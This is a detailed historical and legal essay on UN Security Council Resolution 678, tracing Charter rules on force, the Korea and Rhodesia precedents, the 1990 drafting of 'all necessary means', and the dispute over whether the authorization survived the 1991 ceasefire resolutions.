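# Security Council Resolution 678 and the reuse of open-ended authorizations of force

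## How the Security Council authorized force before 1990

On November 29, 1990, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 678, which permitted states to use "all necessary means" against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait that August. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait early the next year. The resolution had no end date. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, both governments argued that the 1990 authorization was in effect again and made their invasion lawful. The dispute over that argument is about how far an authorization to use force extends and who may declare that it has ended. Both questions are older than Resolution 678 and arise from how the UN regulates force.

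### The Charter's rules

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the organization's 1945 founding treaty, forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes.

The Charter allows two main exceptions to its ban on force. The first is self-defense under Article 51, which lets a state respond to an armed attack, alone or with allies, until the Council "has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". The state must immediately report what it does to the Council. The second is enforcement action by the Council under Chapter VII. Levin (2024) sets out the sequence in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.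 It may then impose measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as trade sanctions. Article 42 lets it use air, sea or land forces if it considers that such measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it need not try sanctions first. The Council makes the judgment at each step, and nothing in Articles 39 to 42 gives that power to a single government.

The Council has fifteen members. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* explains that the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain sit permanently, and that the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes, and Article 27 of the Charter says that these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, an abstention by a permanent member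 does not block a resolution, although a literal reading of Article 27 would require all five to vote yes. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a website that keeps a standard handbook up to date, records a resolution that passed in 2020 with only one permanent member in favor. A permanent member's "no" does block a resolution, and it is called a veto if the draft would otherwise have passed. The same rule protects any permission the Council has granted, because a permanent member can also veto a decision to end it (lawyers call this the reverse veto).

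Most Council decisions take the form of resolutions. A resolution has a preamble, which gives the background, and operative paragraphs (OPs), usually numbered, which decide, demand or authorize something. The Council can also issue a statement by its president, an office that rotates among the members every month. Members agree on these statements by consensus, without a vote. Sievers and Daws (2016), in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, point out that the Charter refers only to "decisions" and never uses the word "resolution", so a text's legal effect depends on its content, not its format. The common view that presidential statements are not legally binding, which appears in CFR Education's classroom guide *Boko Haram in Nigeria in 2017 (UNSC)*, is therefore a little too simple. Sievers and Daws list seven statements from 2015 in which the Council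 "demands" something, such as that the armed group Boko Haram release its captives. Still, Council members put most mandatory provisions into resolutions, because governments take those more seriously, and none of the seven statements authorizes the use of force.

### The army that never came about

The Charter's drafters expected the Council to use forces that members had agreed in advance to provide, rather than look for volunteers. Article 43 obliges members to make armed forces available to the Council "on its call", under agreements that the Council was to negotiate "as soon as possible". A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, would direct those forces. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement.

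The Council made only one serious attempt to arrange for member states to supply it with forces. In February 1946 it told the Military Staff Committee to study the matter, and the committee reported in April 1947. Levin writes that the committee had agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles but had split over what each country should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted the five permanent members to supply forces equal in strength and composition. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, so that one country might send mostly ships and another mostly infantry. Soviet negotiators feared that unequal contributions would favor their Western rivals, while the Americans argued that requiring equality would make it harder to draw on countries with small armies. The Council failed to settle the point and dropped the report after July 15, 1947. The usual explanation is the Cold War, but Levin notes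 that governments also did not want to give up control of their own troops.

One of the articles that the Council never reached dealt with how an operation ends. In the United Nations' *Article 43*, an entry in the organization's digest of its own practice, the rival drafts stand side by side. The four-power text said that forces should withdraw "as soon as possible" after completing their task, at a time that the Council would fix. The Soviet text gave them thirty to ninety days, unless the Council decided otherwise. That may look like a clerical difference, but the veto makes it a large one. Under the first text a permanent member could hold up a withdrawal by refusing to agree on a date. Under the second, troops could stay past the limit only by a fresh decision, which any permanent member could stop. (Neither draft said who would declare the task complete.)

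### Permission to willing states

The Council had no troops of its own, so it could use force only if states volunteered to fight. Many governments at the San Francisco conference of 1945, which adopted the Charter, thought this would be lawful only once Article 43 agreements were in place. In a 1962 advisory opinion about who should pay for peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected the idea that the lack of these agreements had "left the Security Council impotent in the face of an emergency situation". Chesterman (2000), in *Just War or Just Peace?*, concludes that the Council needs the agreements only to compel states to take part, and that volunteers can act with its permission without them. Lawyers still disagree about which article supplies the power, though by Chesterman's account few contested the practice itself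 after about 1996.

Authorizing states to use force lets the Council act when it otherwise could not. It can rely on a working army with its own commanders, supplies and budget, and no government has to fight against its will.

When the Council authorizes states to use force, it gives up control over the operation. Chesterman borrows a distinction from Danesh Sarooshi, another scholar of the Council, between authorizing, which confers a limited power, and delegating, which also passes on discretion. Council resolutions use the word "authorize", but in Chesterman's view they usually delegate. The states that carry out the operation command the troops and choose when to strike. Unless the resolution says otherwise, they also judge how much force the goal requires and whether they have reached it. The Council can enforce only what some capable state already wants to do. Chesterman finds this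 closer to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, than to the plan of 1945, because the League's council could only advise its members, and each decided for itself whether to fight.

Sarooshi argues that delegation is lawful only if the mandate is reasonably clear, the Council keeps some supervision, and those acting under the mandate have a duty to report back. Lawfulness therefore depends heavily on how the resolution is drafted. Before 1990 the Council had drafted an authorization of this kind only twice, and the two texts differed greatly.

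### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950. The Council could respond only because the Soviet representative, who could have vetoed any action, was absent. He had stayed away since January to protest the seating of China's Nationalist government, which had lost the mainland to the Communists and now ruled only Taiwan. The Council determined that the attack was a breach of the peace and told the North to withdraw to the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. Two days later, *Resolution 83 (1950)* recommended that members give South Korea the help it needed to repel the attack and to "restore international peace and security in the area".

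The text passed with seven votes, the minimum required in what was then an eleven-member Council. Yugoslavia voted against it, and Egypt and India did not take part. On July 7 a further resolution placed the operation under American command and allowed it to fly the UN flag. In return, the Council asked the United States for reports "as appropriate". Chesterman calls the text "conspicuously vague" about the authority it conferred. It set no end date and no geographical limit beyond the words "in the area".

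Because the Council only recommended help, some lawyers have argued that the coalition was exercising collective self-defense under Article 51. Chesterman thinks it more plausible to treat the operation as Council enforcement, given what governments said at the time and what the Council did later. The choice affects how far the troops could go, because self-defense covers only what is needed to defeat an attack, while the limits of a Council mandate depend on its wording.

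By the end of September 1950 the UN forces had pushed the North Korean army back to the 38th parallel, and in October they crossed it. If the mandate was to repel the attack, they had arguably already fulfilled it. The United States and its allies relied instead on the call to "restore international peace and security in the area", arguing that peace would not be secure while the North Korean army could regroup behind the parallel. The Soviet Union rejected that reading, and India, which had accepted the call to defend the South, also opposed the crossing. Both readings fit the text, because the phrase describes a condition and a government can always say that the condition does not yet hold.

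The Council could not settle the matter because the Soviet representative had returned on August 1 and could veto any clarification. Western governments took the question to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On October 7 the Assembly recommended "all appropriate steps" to ensure stable conditions throughout Korea, and the governments that favored the crossing treated this as approval. China entered the war the same month. The Assembly's vote gave those governments political support, but the Charter leaves binding decisions on force to the Council, and no court ruled on what the phrase in Resolution 83 had permitted. Chesterman reports that most writers came to regard Korea as an aberration. Resolution 678 used the phrase again forty years later.

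### Rhodesia, 1966

Over the next four decades, the permanent members disagreed too often for the Council to authorize another operation like the one in Korea. Chesterman counts 279 vetoes between 1946 and 1989. In the Congo, from 1961, the Council let UN troops use force to prevent a civil war, but those troops answered to the UN Secretary-General. After Korea, the Council authorized a state to use force only once before 1990, for a much smaller operation.

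In November 1965 the white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence to avoid majority rule. The Council called for a voluntary oil embargo. Rhodesia had no coast, but a pipeline ran to it from Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique, and by March 1966 British warships were watching the approaches to the port. They had no right to stop a foreign ship without the consent of the country whose flag it flew. Mobley's *The Beira Patrol* (2002) uses declassified British files to describe what followed. The Greek-flagged tanker *Joanna V* headed for Beira, Greece refused permission to divert it, and on April 5 a British frigate could only escort it into port while the world's press watched.

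Britain had tried to keep Chapter VII out of the dispute. Prime Minister Harold Wilson had written in March that if Britain admitted Rhodesia was a threat to the peace, "there is no knowing where we may find ourselves". Many African and Asian governments wanted military action against the colony and wider sanctions, and a determination under Article 39 would open the way to both. So when Britain needed the Council's permission, it drafted the request as narrowly as it could. *Resolution 221 (1966)* passed on April 9 by ten votes to none, with France and the Soviet Union among the five that abstained. It determined that the situation was a threat to the peace. Paragraph 5 called upon Britain alone to prevent, "by the use of force if necessary", the arrival at Beira of ships "reasonably believed to be carrying oil destined for Southern Rhodesia". It also let Britain seize the tanker *Joanna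 V* if it unloaded at Beira and then left.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether to class this as enforcement, since the Council only "called upon" Britain to act. The limits were clear enough, and British officials took them seriously. When the Defence Ministry wanted to let its captains fire on tankers that ignored warnings, the attorney general advised that any force had to be "necessary" and based on a "reasonable" belief about the cargo. The navy stayed outside Mozambique's territorial waters. Other navies could not simply join in, because the resolution named only Britain, and the British government did not want to reopen the Council debate.

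The patrol failed to cut off Rhodesia's oil. It intercepted 47 tankers in its first five years and let 42 proceed, while oil reached the colony through South Africa and Mozambique's other large port, Lourenço Marques. Mobley thinks Britain should have asked for a broader text that let other navies share the work and extend the blockade. He may be right, but a broader text would also have let governments that wanted a wider confrontation send their own ships, which Britain had drafted OP5 to prevent.

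Like the Korean resolutions, Resolution 221 had no end date. The Defence Ministry asked for years to end the patrol, and the Foreign Office replied that stopping would look like giving up on sanctions. Mobley calls Britain "a prisoner of its own Security Council resolution". The last frigate left on June 25, 1975, the day Mozambique became independent, after the new state had assured London that no oil would cross its territory.

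## November 1990: what Resolution 678 permitted

### From condemnation to a naval blockade

Iraqi troops crossed into Kuwait early on August 2, 1990, and the Council met the same day. In Resolution 660 it condemned the invasion, demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally to the positions it had held on August 1, and called on both countries to negotiate. Fourteen members voted in favor. Yemen, the only Arab state on the Council, took no part in the vote.

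The Council adopted ten more resolutions on the crisis by November 28. Weston (1991) lists them with their votes in *Security Council Resolution 678 and Persian Gulf Decision Making*. The Council imposed a trade embargo on August 6. It then declared Iraq's annexation of Kuwait void, demanded protection for foreign hostages and embassies, extended the embargo to air traffic, and condemned an Iraqi attempt to alter Kuwait's population and destroy its civil records. Resolution 678 permitted force to carry out these resolutions too, so on any reading it permitted more than forcing Iraq's army out of Kuwait.

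Only one of the ten, Resolution 665 of August 25, dealt with force. Thomas Pickering, then the American ambassador to the UN, describes its origin in ADST's oral history *The 1991 Iraq War* (2015). Iraqi oil tankers were heading down the Gulf in defiance of the embargo, and the US military wanted to seize them whether or not the Council agreed. Pickering asked Washington for 24 hours to get a resolution, arguing that if the United States acted without the Council, the coalition would lose its legal basis and perhaps some of its Arab members. The Council then called on states with ships in the area to use "such measures commensurate to the specific circumstances as may be necessary" to halt shipping and inspect cargoes. "We didn't say use force as I remember, but it was clearly implied," Pickering recalls.

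Cuba and Yemen abstained on Resolution 665. Yemen's representative objected that the Council was granting unclear powers without defining its own role in supervising them. Still, the resolution gave the navies one task, much as the Council had done with British ships off Beira in 1966, and asked them to coordinate through the Military Staff Committee "as appropriate". Three months later, in Resolution 678, the Council used a similar euphemism to authorize a land war without those limits.

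### Why the text does not mention force

By mid-October the American government had concluded that sanctions alone would not move Iraq, and James Baker, the secretary of state, wanted the Council to authorize war. Military Times' *Master Negotiator* (2021), an excerpt from Diana Villiers Negroponte's history of Baker's diplomacy, reports that the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, doubted the wisdom of asking because she feared that a failed attempt would leave the United States alone against Iraq. The administration also believed that it could already fight under Article 51, in collective self-defense of Kuwait. Baker says so in his interview for Frontline's *Oral History*, and explains that a vote would help to win over an American public then heavily against war and keep the conflict from looking like America and the West against the Arab world.

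Baker had until the end of November, when the Council's rotating presidency would pass from the United States to Yemen. In *All Necessary Means*, an excerpt from his memoirs, Baker (1995) writes that he wanted a "clean, unambiguous statement" authorizing force without requiring it. He proposed the wording "all necessary means, including the use of force". If the Soviet Union objected to the explicit mention of force, he could drop it, because Robert Kimmitt, an under secretary of state, had researched the law and concluded that "all necessary means" would be enough to wage war.

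The Soviet Union did object. Baker told Frontline that its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, preferred the short phrase because it was "a little bit ambiguous". Soviet troops had left Afghanistan only the year before, Iraq was a Soviet client, and a vote for an American war in the Gulf would have been hard to defend at home. Baker met Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, on November 8. In the Soviet record of the meeting, published in National Security Archive's *Excerpts from Record of Conversation between M.S. Gorbachev and J. Baker* (1990), Baker explains that the text would not mention military action, but that speakers in the Council's debate would make clear that it permitted force. Gorbachev asked whether the text would merely not exclude force. Baker answered that it would go further and allow it.

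According to Negroponte in Military Times, Gorbachev wanted the Council to pass two resolutions instead, one authorizing force after six weeks and another ordering hostilities to begin. Baker disliked the idea because he thought it would look weak to Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, and he doubted that he could get the second vote. Under the resolution the Council adopted, the coalition could attack after the deadline without a second vote.

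Baker visited twelve countries in eighteen days to collect support, by what he calls "cajoling, extracting, threatening and occasionally buying votes". He recalls in another excerpt from the memoirs, *Baker Twists Arms of Yemen, Colombia and Malaysia* (1995), that he let Yemen's president know $70 million a year in American aid was at risk. When Malaysia's foreign minister asked whether he was proposing to threaten war, Baker replied that the resolution would be general and "would not mention the word force". The vagueness was useful with hesitant governments, although he had already told Moscow that the speeches would make the meaning clear.

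On November 29 foreign ministers took most of the seats, and Baker chaired the meeting. Twelve members voted for Resolution 678, Cuba and Yemen voted against it, and China abstained. "The words authorize the use of force," Baker told the Council, adding that the purpose was to bring about a peaceful outcome. China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, read the words the same way and gave that as his reason for not voting in favor. Those present must have understood that the Council had permitted a war, but the scope of that war was much less clear.

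### Operative paragraph 2

In operative paragraph 1 of the final text, the Council demands that Iraq comply with Resolution 660 and "all subsequent relevant resolutions", and allows it "one final opportunity, as a pause of goodwill" (UN Security Council, 1990). The authorization is a single sentence in operative paragraph 2.

Resolution 678 authorizes "Member States co-operating with the Government of Kuwait" but does not name them. The Council had put the Korean operation under American command in 1950, and had named Britain in 1966. Under Resolution 678, a state qualified by cooperating with Kuwait and did not need the Council's approval to do so. The reference to Kuwait does suggest that the Council had Kuwait's war in mind, and a state acting for reasons unrelated to Kuwait would be hard to fit under it.

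The permission takes effect "unless Iraq on or before 15 January 1991 fully implements" the earlier resolutions. The date was a compromise between giving Iraq time to comply and leaving time for an attack. Baker had mentioned January 1 to Gorbachev when they met, and warned him that after February 1 the rains, Ramadan and the pilgrimage season would rule out an attack until the autumn. Negroponte writes that in the later bargaining the Soviets asked for January 30 and the Americans for January 15.

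January 15 was the deadline for Iraq to comply, though people sometimes describe it as the resolution's time limit. Under OP2, the coalition could use force only after that date, and the permission had no expiry date. The paragraph also doesn't name anyone to decide whether Iraq had "fully" complied. This hardly mattered in January 1991, when the Iraqi army was still visibly in Kuwait, but it would matter a great deal for obligations that were harder to check.

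The only restriction in the phrase "all necessary means" is the word "necessary", and the states using force would judge what was necessary. The laws of war still applied, but the Council did not rule out any weapon, target or territory, and it dropped the requirement in Resolution 665 that measures be "commensurate" to the circumstances.

The remaining paragraphs add little. In OP3 the Council asks all states to give "appropriate support". In OP4 it asks the states concerned to keep it "regularly informed", without setting an interval or saying what the reports should contain. In OP5 it decides to "remain seized of the matter", the usual formula for keeping a subject on the agenda. The resolution does not appoint a commander, provide for the use of the UN flag, create a committee to supervise the campaign or set an end date. To withdraw the permission, the Council would have to pass another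 resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto.

Resolution 678 allowed states to use force for two purposes. One was to make Iraq obey Resolution 660 and "all subsequent relevant resolutions". The other was to bring back peace and security "in the area". Lawyers have disagreed about how broadly to read each purpose, and American and British lawyers relied on the broader readings in 2002 and 2003.

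### Which resolutions were "subsequent"?

The phrase "all subsequent relevant resolutions" can be read narrowly, to mean the ten resolutions that the Council adopted after Resolution 660 and before Resolution 678, or broadly, to also include any it might later adopt on Iraq. Under the broad reading, a member voting for a future demand on Iraq would also be voting to let states enforce it by war, even if the new resolution did not mention force.

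The best evidence for the narrow reading is in the preamble. Its first paragraph lists Resolution 660 and the ten others by number and date. In the second, the Council notes that Iraq refuses to implement Resolution 660 and "the above-mentioned subsequent relevant resolutions". So when "subsequent relevant resolutions" appears in OP2, it already refers to a closed list. The condition in OP2 also depends on "the above-mentioned resolutions". It would be a little odd if Iraq could avoid war by obeying eleven resolutions, but states, once permitted to use force, could use it to enforce an unlimited number.

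Baker's description in Moscow fits this. He told Gorbachev that the Council would sanction all means necessary to implement the UN resolutions "adopted earlier". A separate translation of the conversation from the Wilson Center (1990) has "previously adopted", so the point does not depend on one translator's wording. The evidence is modest, because no written text existed yet, as Baker admitted, and the Council's other members took no part in the conversation.

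The narrow reading of OP2 seems clearly the better one, though the wide reading is possible. Supporters of the wide reading can point out that the drafters used "above-mentioned" for the condition that Iraq had to meet but left it out of the final words of OP2, which state the purpose of the force. Lawyers often presume that such a change of wording is deliberate. A resolution of 1991 or 2002 is also literally "subsequent" to Resolution 660. But the wide reading requires the same phrase to change its meaning between the preamble and OP2. Weston, writing within months of the vote and with no stake in the later dispute, took the closed list for granted when he described Resolution 678 as incorporating Resolution 660 and "the remaining ten resolutions that followed".

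### How much peace, and in what area?

The second purpose, "to restore international peace and security in the area", is harder to interpret. The wording comes almost unchanged from the Korean resolution of June 1950, and governments had already argued over whether it let troops cross the 38th parallel. Anyone drafting in 1990 therefore had reason to know that the phrase could be read broadly.

The wording of OP2 favors treating the restoration of peace and security as a separate aim. OP2 permits force to implement the resolutions "and to restore" peace and security, and the second phrase would be redundant if it meant only Iraqi compliance with those resolutions. The drafters also wrote "in the area" when they could easily have written "in Kuwait". The Council itself later treated the restoration of peace as a goal in its own right. The preamble to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687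 (1991)* (1991), which set out the ceasefire terms in April 1991, refers to restoring peace and security in the area as an objective "set out in its recent resolutions". That shows the Council had such an objective, but it does not settle how far individual states could go in pursuing it by force.

The case for a narrower meaning rests on context. The Council had been dealing with one breach of the peace, the invasion of Kuwait, and every resolution on its list arose from it. A month before the vote, in Resolution 674, the Council had decided to keep the matter on its agenda until Kuwait regained its independence and peace returned "in conformity with the relevant resolutions". The Council mentioned peace separately from Kuwait's independence, but judged it by the resolutions it had already passed. Pickering, who worked on the final wording in New York, told ADST that the purpose of Resolution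 678 was in effect to "liberate Kuwait". Negroponte recounts that Baker also toured the region before the war to reassure allies that the coalition did not intend to occupy Iraq or remove Saddam Hussein. Such a promise is not a legal limit, however, because a government can hold a wide permission and choose to use only part of it.

Council members expressed both views at the November 29 meeting. Yemen's ambassador, Abdalla al-Ashtal, said that the draft went beyond enforcing the Council's earlier resolutions, and that the states with armies in the region would decide for themselves what restoring peace required. Malaysia's foreign minister, Abu Hassan, voted for the text but insisted that it was no blank cheque, and that the Council had approved nothing outside the context of its resolutions on Kuwait. He warned against the "virtual destruction" of Iraq, a phrase he had already used when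 speaking to Baker in Los Angeles.

Al-Ashtal, who opposed the resolution, read it broadly, while Malaysia, which supported it, read it narrowly. Lawyers usually give more weight to what supporters say, because opponents have a motive to exaggerate what a text would allow. But Malaysia cast only one of the twelve votes in favor, and nobody amended the draft to include its understanding. Al-Ashtal's objection also fairly described how the words would work in practice, whatever their proper meaning.

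A middle reading fits the text better than either extreme. Restoring peace in the area could be a separate aim and still concern only the danger that the invasion had created. It could then cover, for example, destroying forces that might attack Kuwait again as soon as the coalition left, but it would be much harder to stretch to a change of government in Baghdad or an unrelated threat years later. Even the narrowest reading allowed some fighting inside Iraq, since an army may need to strike supply lines and airfields across a border to free the territory on the other side. The coalition was therefore not necessarily relying on the wider purpose when it began bombing Iraq on January 17, 1991, although its attacks on weapons plants perhaps came closest to doing so.

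### Whose war was it?

Iraq's ambassador, Abdul Amir al-Anbari, made a more basic objection at the same meeting. He argued that the Charter let the Council use force only collectively, under its own command and with the help of the Military Staff Committee, and did not let it delegate the use of force to the United States and its allies. Cuba likewise complained that the draft bypassed the Charter's procedures. Al-Ashtal called the draft "a classic example of authority without accountability" and observed that the troops would fight under national flags and commanders.

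Iraq had an interest in the outcome, but the legal argument had respectable support. Article 106, a transitional provision, refers to Article 43 agreements enabling the Council to begin "the exercise of its responsibilities under Article 42". This supports the view, already common in 1945, that the Council needed those agreements first. Schachter (1991), in *United Nations Law in the Gulf Conflict*, accepts this reading of Article 106 but replies that nothing in Articles 42 to 45 expressly stops states from volunteering forces to carry out the Council's resolutions. The Council's earlier practice and the World Court's 1962 opinion make his answer the stronger one.

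Resolution 678 does not specify which power the Council had used, because it cites Chapter VII as a whole and no particular article. Schachter reports that Carl-August Fleischhauer, the UN's legal counsel, told a conference in April 1991 that the resolution did not rest on Article 42. Fleischhauer said it had not provided for enforcement action by the United Nations, "let alone under its command". Schachter and Eugene Rostow, an American law professor, both saw a basis in collective self-defense, a right that the Council had affirmed when it imposed the embargo in August. Weston thought this basis was uncertain at best, because he considered a passing reference to self-defense in a resolution about trade weak support for "all-out war".

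Whether Resolution 678 endorsed the defense of Kuwait or created a new permission under Chapter VII affects how long the permission could last. If the Council merely endorsed the defense, force would have to stop once Kuwait was safe, and the words about peace in the area would add very little. If it created a new permission, the limits would have to come from OP2, which leaves questions open. Schachter rejected a suggestion by another lawyer, Mary Ellen O'Connell, that a veto of the resolution would have barred the coalition from acting in self-defense. He argued that a veto can stop the Council from approving an act but cannot make an otherwise lawful act unlawful. On that view, which suited Washington, the coalition could have fought without the resolution, and its value was largely political. Schachter thought it was probably decisive in getting Congress to approve the war in January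 1991.

Weston's main complaint was that the Council had avoided "direct UN responsibility and accountability" for the force it authorized and had left policy almost entirely to the United States. He also argued that it had given up on peaceful pressure too soon. He cited Colombia's Luis Fernando Jaramillo, who voted for the resolution but told the Council that its job was "not merely to threaten Iraq and hope for the best" but to create a framework for negotiations.

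Weston was also troubled by how Baker had won the votes. China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, received an invitation to Washington at the time of the vote, and the World Bank approved a $114 million loan to China five days after it. Weston suggests that if American pressure had made China's abstention involuntary, one could treat it as a veto, which would void the resolution. This is his weakest argument, because governments bargain over most important votes and Qian had explained his abstention as a matter of Chinese policy. If inducements could turn an abstention into a veto, few contested resolutions would be safe from the same challenge.

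The criticism about control is stronger, and the conduct of the war supports it. Weston cites reports that American resistance kept the Council from holding open meetings for weeks during the critical period of the conflict. A UN mission to Iraq in March 1991 described the damage as "near-apocalyptic". Schachter, who was far more sympathetic to the coalition, conceded that the bombing had caused enormous devastation and that the legal rules protecting civilians "did not have much practical effect". The Council had asked only to be kept informed and had set no standard for judging what it was told.

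Schachter was nevertheless hopeful, because the Council had acted against a plain case of aggression and governments might now take the Charter seriously as a shared responsibility. But Bruce Russett and James Sutterlin, in a 1991 *Foreign Affairs* article that Weston quotes, doubted that members would readily agree to the same procedure again, since it had given them so little say over the fighting or its end. They also asked whether the Council could expect to control the terms of peace after having no control over the war.

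## 1991: whether the permission survived the ceasefire

The coalition itself decided to stop fighting. President George H. W. Bush suspended offensive operations on February 28, 1991, the day after Kuwait's liberation. By then Iraq's foreign minister had written to the Council accepting all twelve of its resolutions. The Council, which had not run the war, set the terms of peace in two resolutions over the next five weeks, but it did not state plainly in either one whether the permission it gave in November 1990 had ended.

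### "Remain valid"

On March 2 the Council adopted *Security Council resolution 686 (1991)* by eleven votes to one, with Cuba against and China, India and Yemen abstaining. The Council noted that the coalition had suspended its attacks, and it made eight demands of Iraq. Under OP2 Iraq had to rescind its annexation of Kuwait, accept liability in principle for the damage, release the civilians it had detained and begin returning stolen property. Under OP3 it had to stop hostile or provocative acts, send commanders to arrange the military side of a ceasefire, release prisoners of war, and help find mines and any chemical or biological weapons in Kuwait and in the parts of Iraq where coalition troops were temporarily present. OP7 required Iraq to notify the Council when it had met these demands.

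In OP4, the Council recognized that the provisions of paragraph 2 of Resolution 678, which contained the permission to use force, "remain valid" "during the period required for Iraq to comply" with OP2 and OP3. Because the verb is "recognizes" and not "decides", the Council was treating the permission as already in force, not granting it again. The speeches from that evening, quoted in James Fry's *Remaining Valid* (2007), leave little doubt that the coalition could start fighting again if Iraq refused the terms, and that the American and Cuban ambassadors both understood this. Pickering, the American ambassador, told the Council that until Iraq had clearly complied, the provisions of Resolution 678 "clearly will remain in effect". Cuba's ambassador complained that the draft repeated the same thing "with almost sick emphasis".

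How long the permission would last is less clear. "The period required" could mean the weeks a willing government would need to do eight fairly simple things, or however long Iraq actually took. Operative paragraph 4 sets no end date and names nobody to certify that Iraq has finished.

Coalition and Iraqi commanders agreed to a ceasefire on the ground on March 3.

### The terms of April 3

A month later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 by twelve votes to one. Cuba again voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The resolution has 34 operative paragraphs, compared with five in Resolution 678, and covers subjects ranging from Iraq's foreign debt to terrorism.

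Operative paragraphs 8 to 13 set out the disarmament duties. Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons and of ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. A new special commission would inspect those sites and any others it chose, while the International Atomic Energy Agency would take custody of material usable in nuclear weapons. Iraq also had to promise not to acquire such weapons again and accept monitoring with no end date. The eleven resolutions Iraq was defying in January 1991 contained no such duties.

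The Council attached a penalty to the disarmament steps. Under OP22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would end only when the Council had approved a program for paying compensation and agreed that Iraq had completed those steps. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported the next day that strict sanctions would "continue to ensure Iraq's compliance".

The Council demanded respect for the border that Iraq and Kuwait had agreed in 1963 and set up a demilitarized zone with UN observers. In paragraph 4, it decided to "guarantee the inviolability" of the boundary and to take "as appropriate, all necessary measures to that end". This wording closely resembles that of Resolution 678, but here the Council promised to act itself and did not authorize anyone else to do so.

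Under OP33, a "formal cease-fire" would take effect between Iraq on one side and Kuwait and the states cooperating with it on the other once Iraq officially notified the Secretary-General and the Council of "its acceptance of the above provisions". Iraq accepted on April 6. In OP34 the Council kept the subject on its agenda and undertook to take whatever "further steps" might be needed to implement the resolution and to secure peace and security in the region. The Council now listed among its own tasks the restoration of peace in the area, which it had authorized willing states to carry out in November 1990.

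### The case that the permission ended

In *Submission to the Iraq Inquiry*, Alex Mills and Kimberley Trapp (2010) told Britain's public inquiry into the 2003 war that the ceasefire had ended the permission for good. Their best textual point is that the Council stated in Resolution 686, in March, that the permission remained valid while Iraq carried out the preliminary terms. In April the same fifteen members left that statement out, although the list of terms was much longer and harder.

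They also rely on OP6, in which the Council noted that once the UN observers had deployed, the conditions would exist for the coalition to end its military presence in Iraq. The troops were there under Resolution 678, so on this view the permission ended when their mission did. The ceasefire also depended on Iraq accepting the terms, which it did within days, not on Iraq carrying them out, which would take years. If the Council had wanted every failure to disarm to put the ceasefire in doubt, it could have made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq carrying out the terms.

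Some British statements support them. David Hannay, the ambassador to the UN, told a closed Council meeting in February 1991 that his government sought the liberation of Kuwait, "no more and no less". In 1993 an interviewer asked John Major, the prime minister, whether he regretted not having dealt more toughly with Saddam Hussein. Major replied that the UN mandate had been enforced and "we had no legal authority to do more". These remarks are awkward for Britain's later position. But Major was explaining why the army had stopped in 1991, so his answer doesn't show what he thought a later breach would permit.

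The main difficulty for this reading is operative paragraph 1 of Resolution 687. In it, the Council affirmed all thirteen earlier resolutions, including Resolution 678, except where it "expressly changed" them to achieve Resolution 687's goals, "including a formal cease-fire". The Council did not declare the permission over in any later paragraph. Fry searched the text for express changes and found only one, a loosening of the 1990 trade embargo to let in food and civilian supplies. He calls the words about a ceasefire at the end of paragraph 1 "mysterious".

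In Resolution 687, the Council said it was changing earlier resolutions to achieve goals that included a formal ceasefire. That wording seems easier to explain if the change is paragraph 33, which declares the ceasefire and refers to Resolution 678 by number. The only earlier resolution that a ceasefire could sensibly change is the one that permitted the fighting. This shows that the ceasefire altered the permission at least while it lasted, but not that it ended the permission permanently.

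### The case that it was only suspended

A ceasefire ordinarily stops the fighting without ending the war. Before the vote on Resolution 687, Yemen's ambassador warned that the draft provided for "only a cease-fire" and that the state of war would continue until hostilities definitively ended. If the Council had only paused the fighting, it may also have only suspended the permission to fight. OP1 fits this reading well, since the Council can still affirm a suspended permission. The reading also predates the 2003 invasion. Fry cites a 1991 article in which Colin Warbrick, a British international lawyer, described Resolution 687 as setting the conditions for "suspending the authorisation".

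The American and British governments based the revival argument on this reading. They argued that if Iraq committed a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to undermine the ceasefire, the suspension would end and states could again use force under Resolution 678.

Resolution 687 has no clause saying that an Iraqi breach would revive the permission to use force. The Council spelled out how inspectors would work, when it would review sanctions and what would lift them, and a rule allowing the war to restart would be a major thing to leave to inference. The text also doesn't support letting individual governments decide whether Iraq was in breach. Wherever the resolution attaches a consequence to Iraq's compliance, as in the paragraphs on sanctions, the Council kept the judgment for itself. It is therefore plausible that the permission could return if the Council found a breach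 serious enough to end the ceasefire. The stronger claim, that Washington or London could make that finding alone, needs support from outside the resolution, which its defenders looked for in the law of treaties and the law of armistices.

### Fry's argument that it never lapsed

Fry, an international lawyer then at the University of Geneva, thought that both sides had missed the important text, OP4 of Resolution 686. In his view, the permission needed no revival because it had never ended. OP4 kept it valid until Iraq met the eight demands and reported having done so. Iraq never did, and no later resolution expressly repealed OP4.

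He cites evidence on whether Iraq had complied. Iraq annulled its annexation decrees on March 5, 1991, but offered to return only four kinds of property: gold, paper money, museum objects and civilian aircraft. Kuwait replied that this left out silver coins, library collections, electronics and much else. In its letter of March 3, Iraq promised compliance, stating that it had "agreed to fulfil its obligations", but did not give the notice of completion that OP7 required. The Council recorded in the preamble to Resolution 687 that many people were still missing and that property "remains unreturned".

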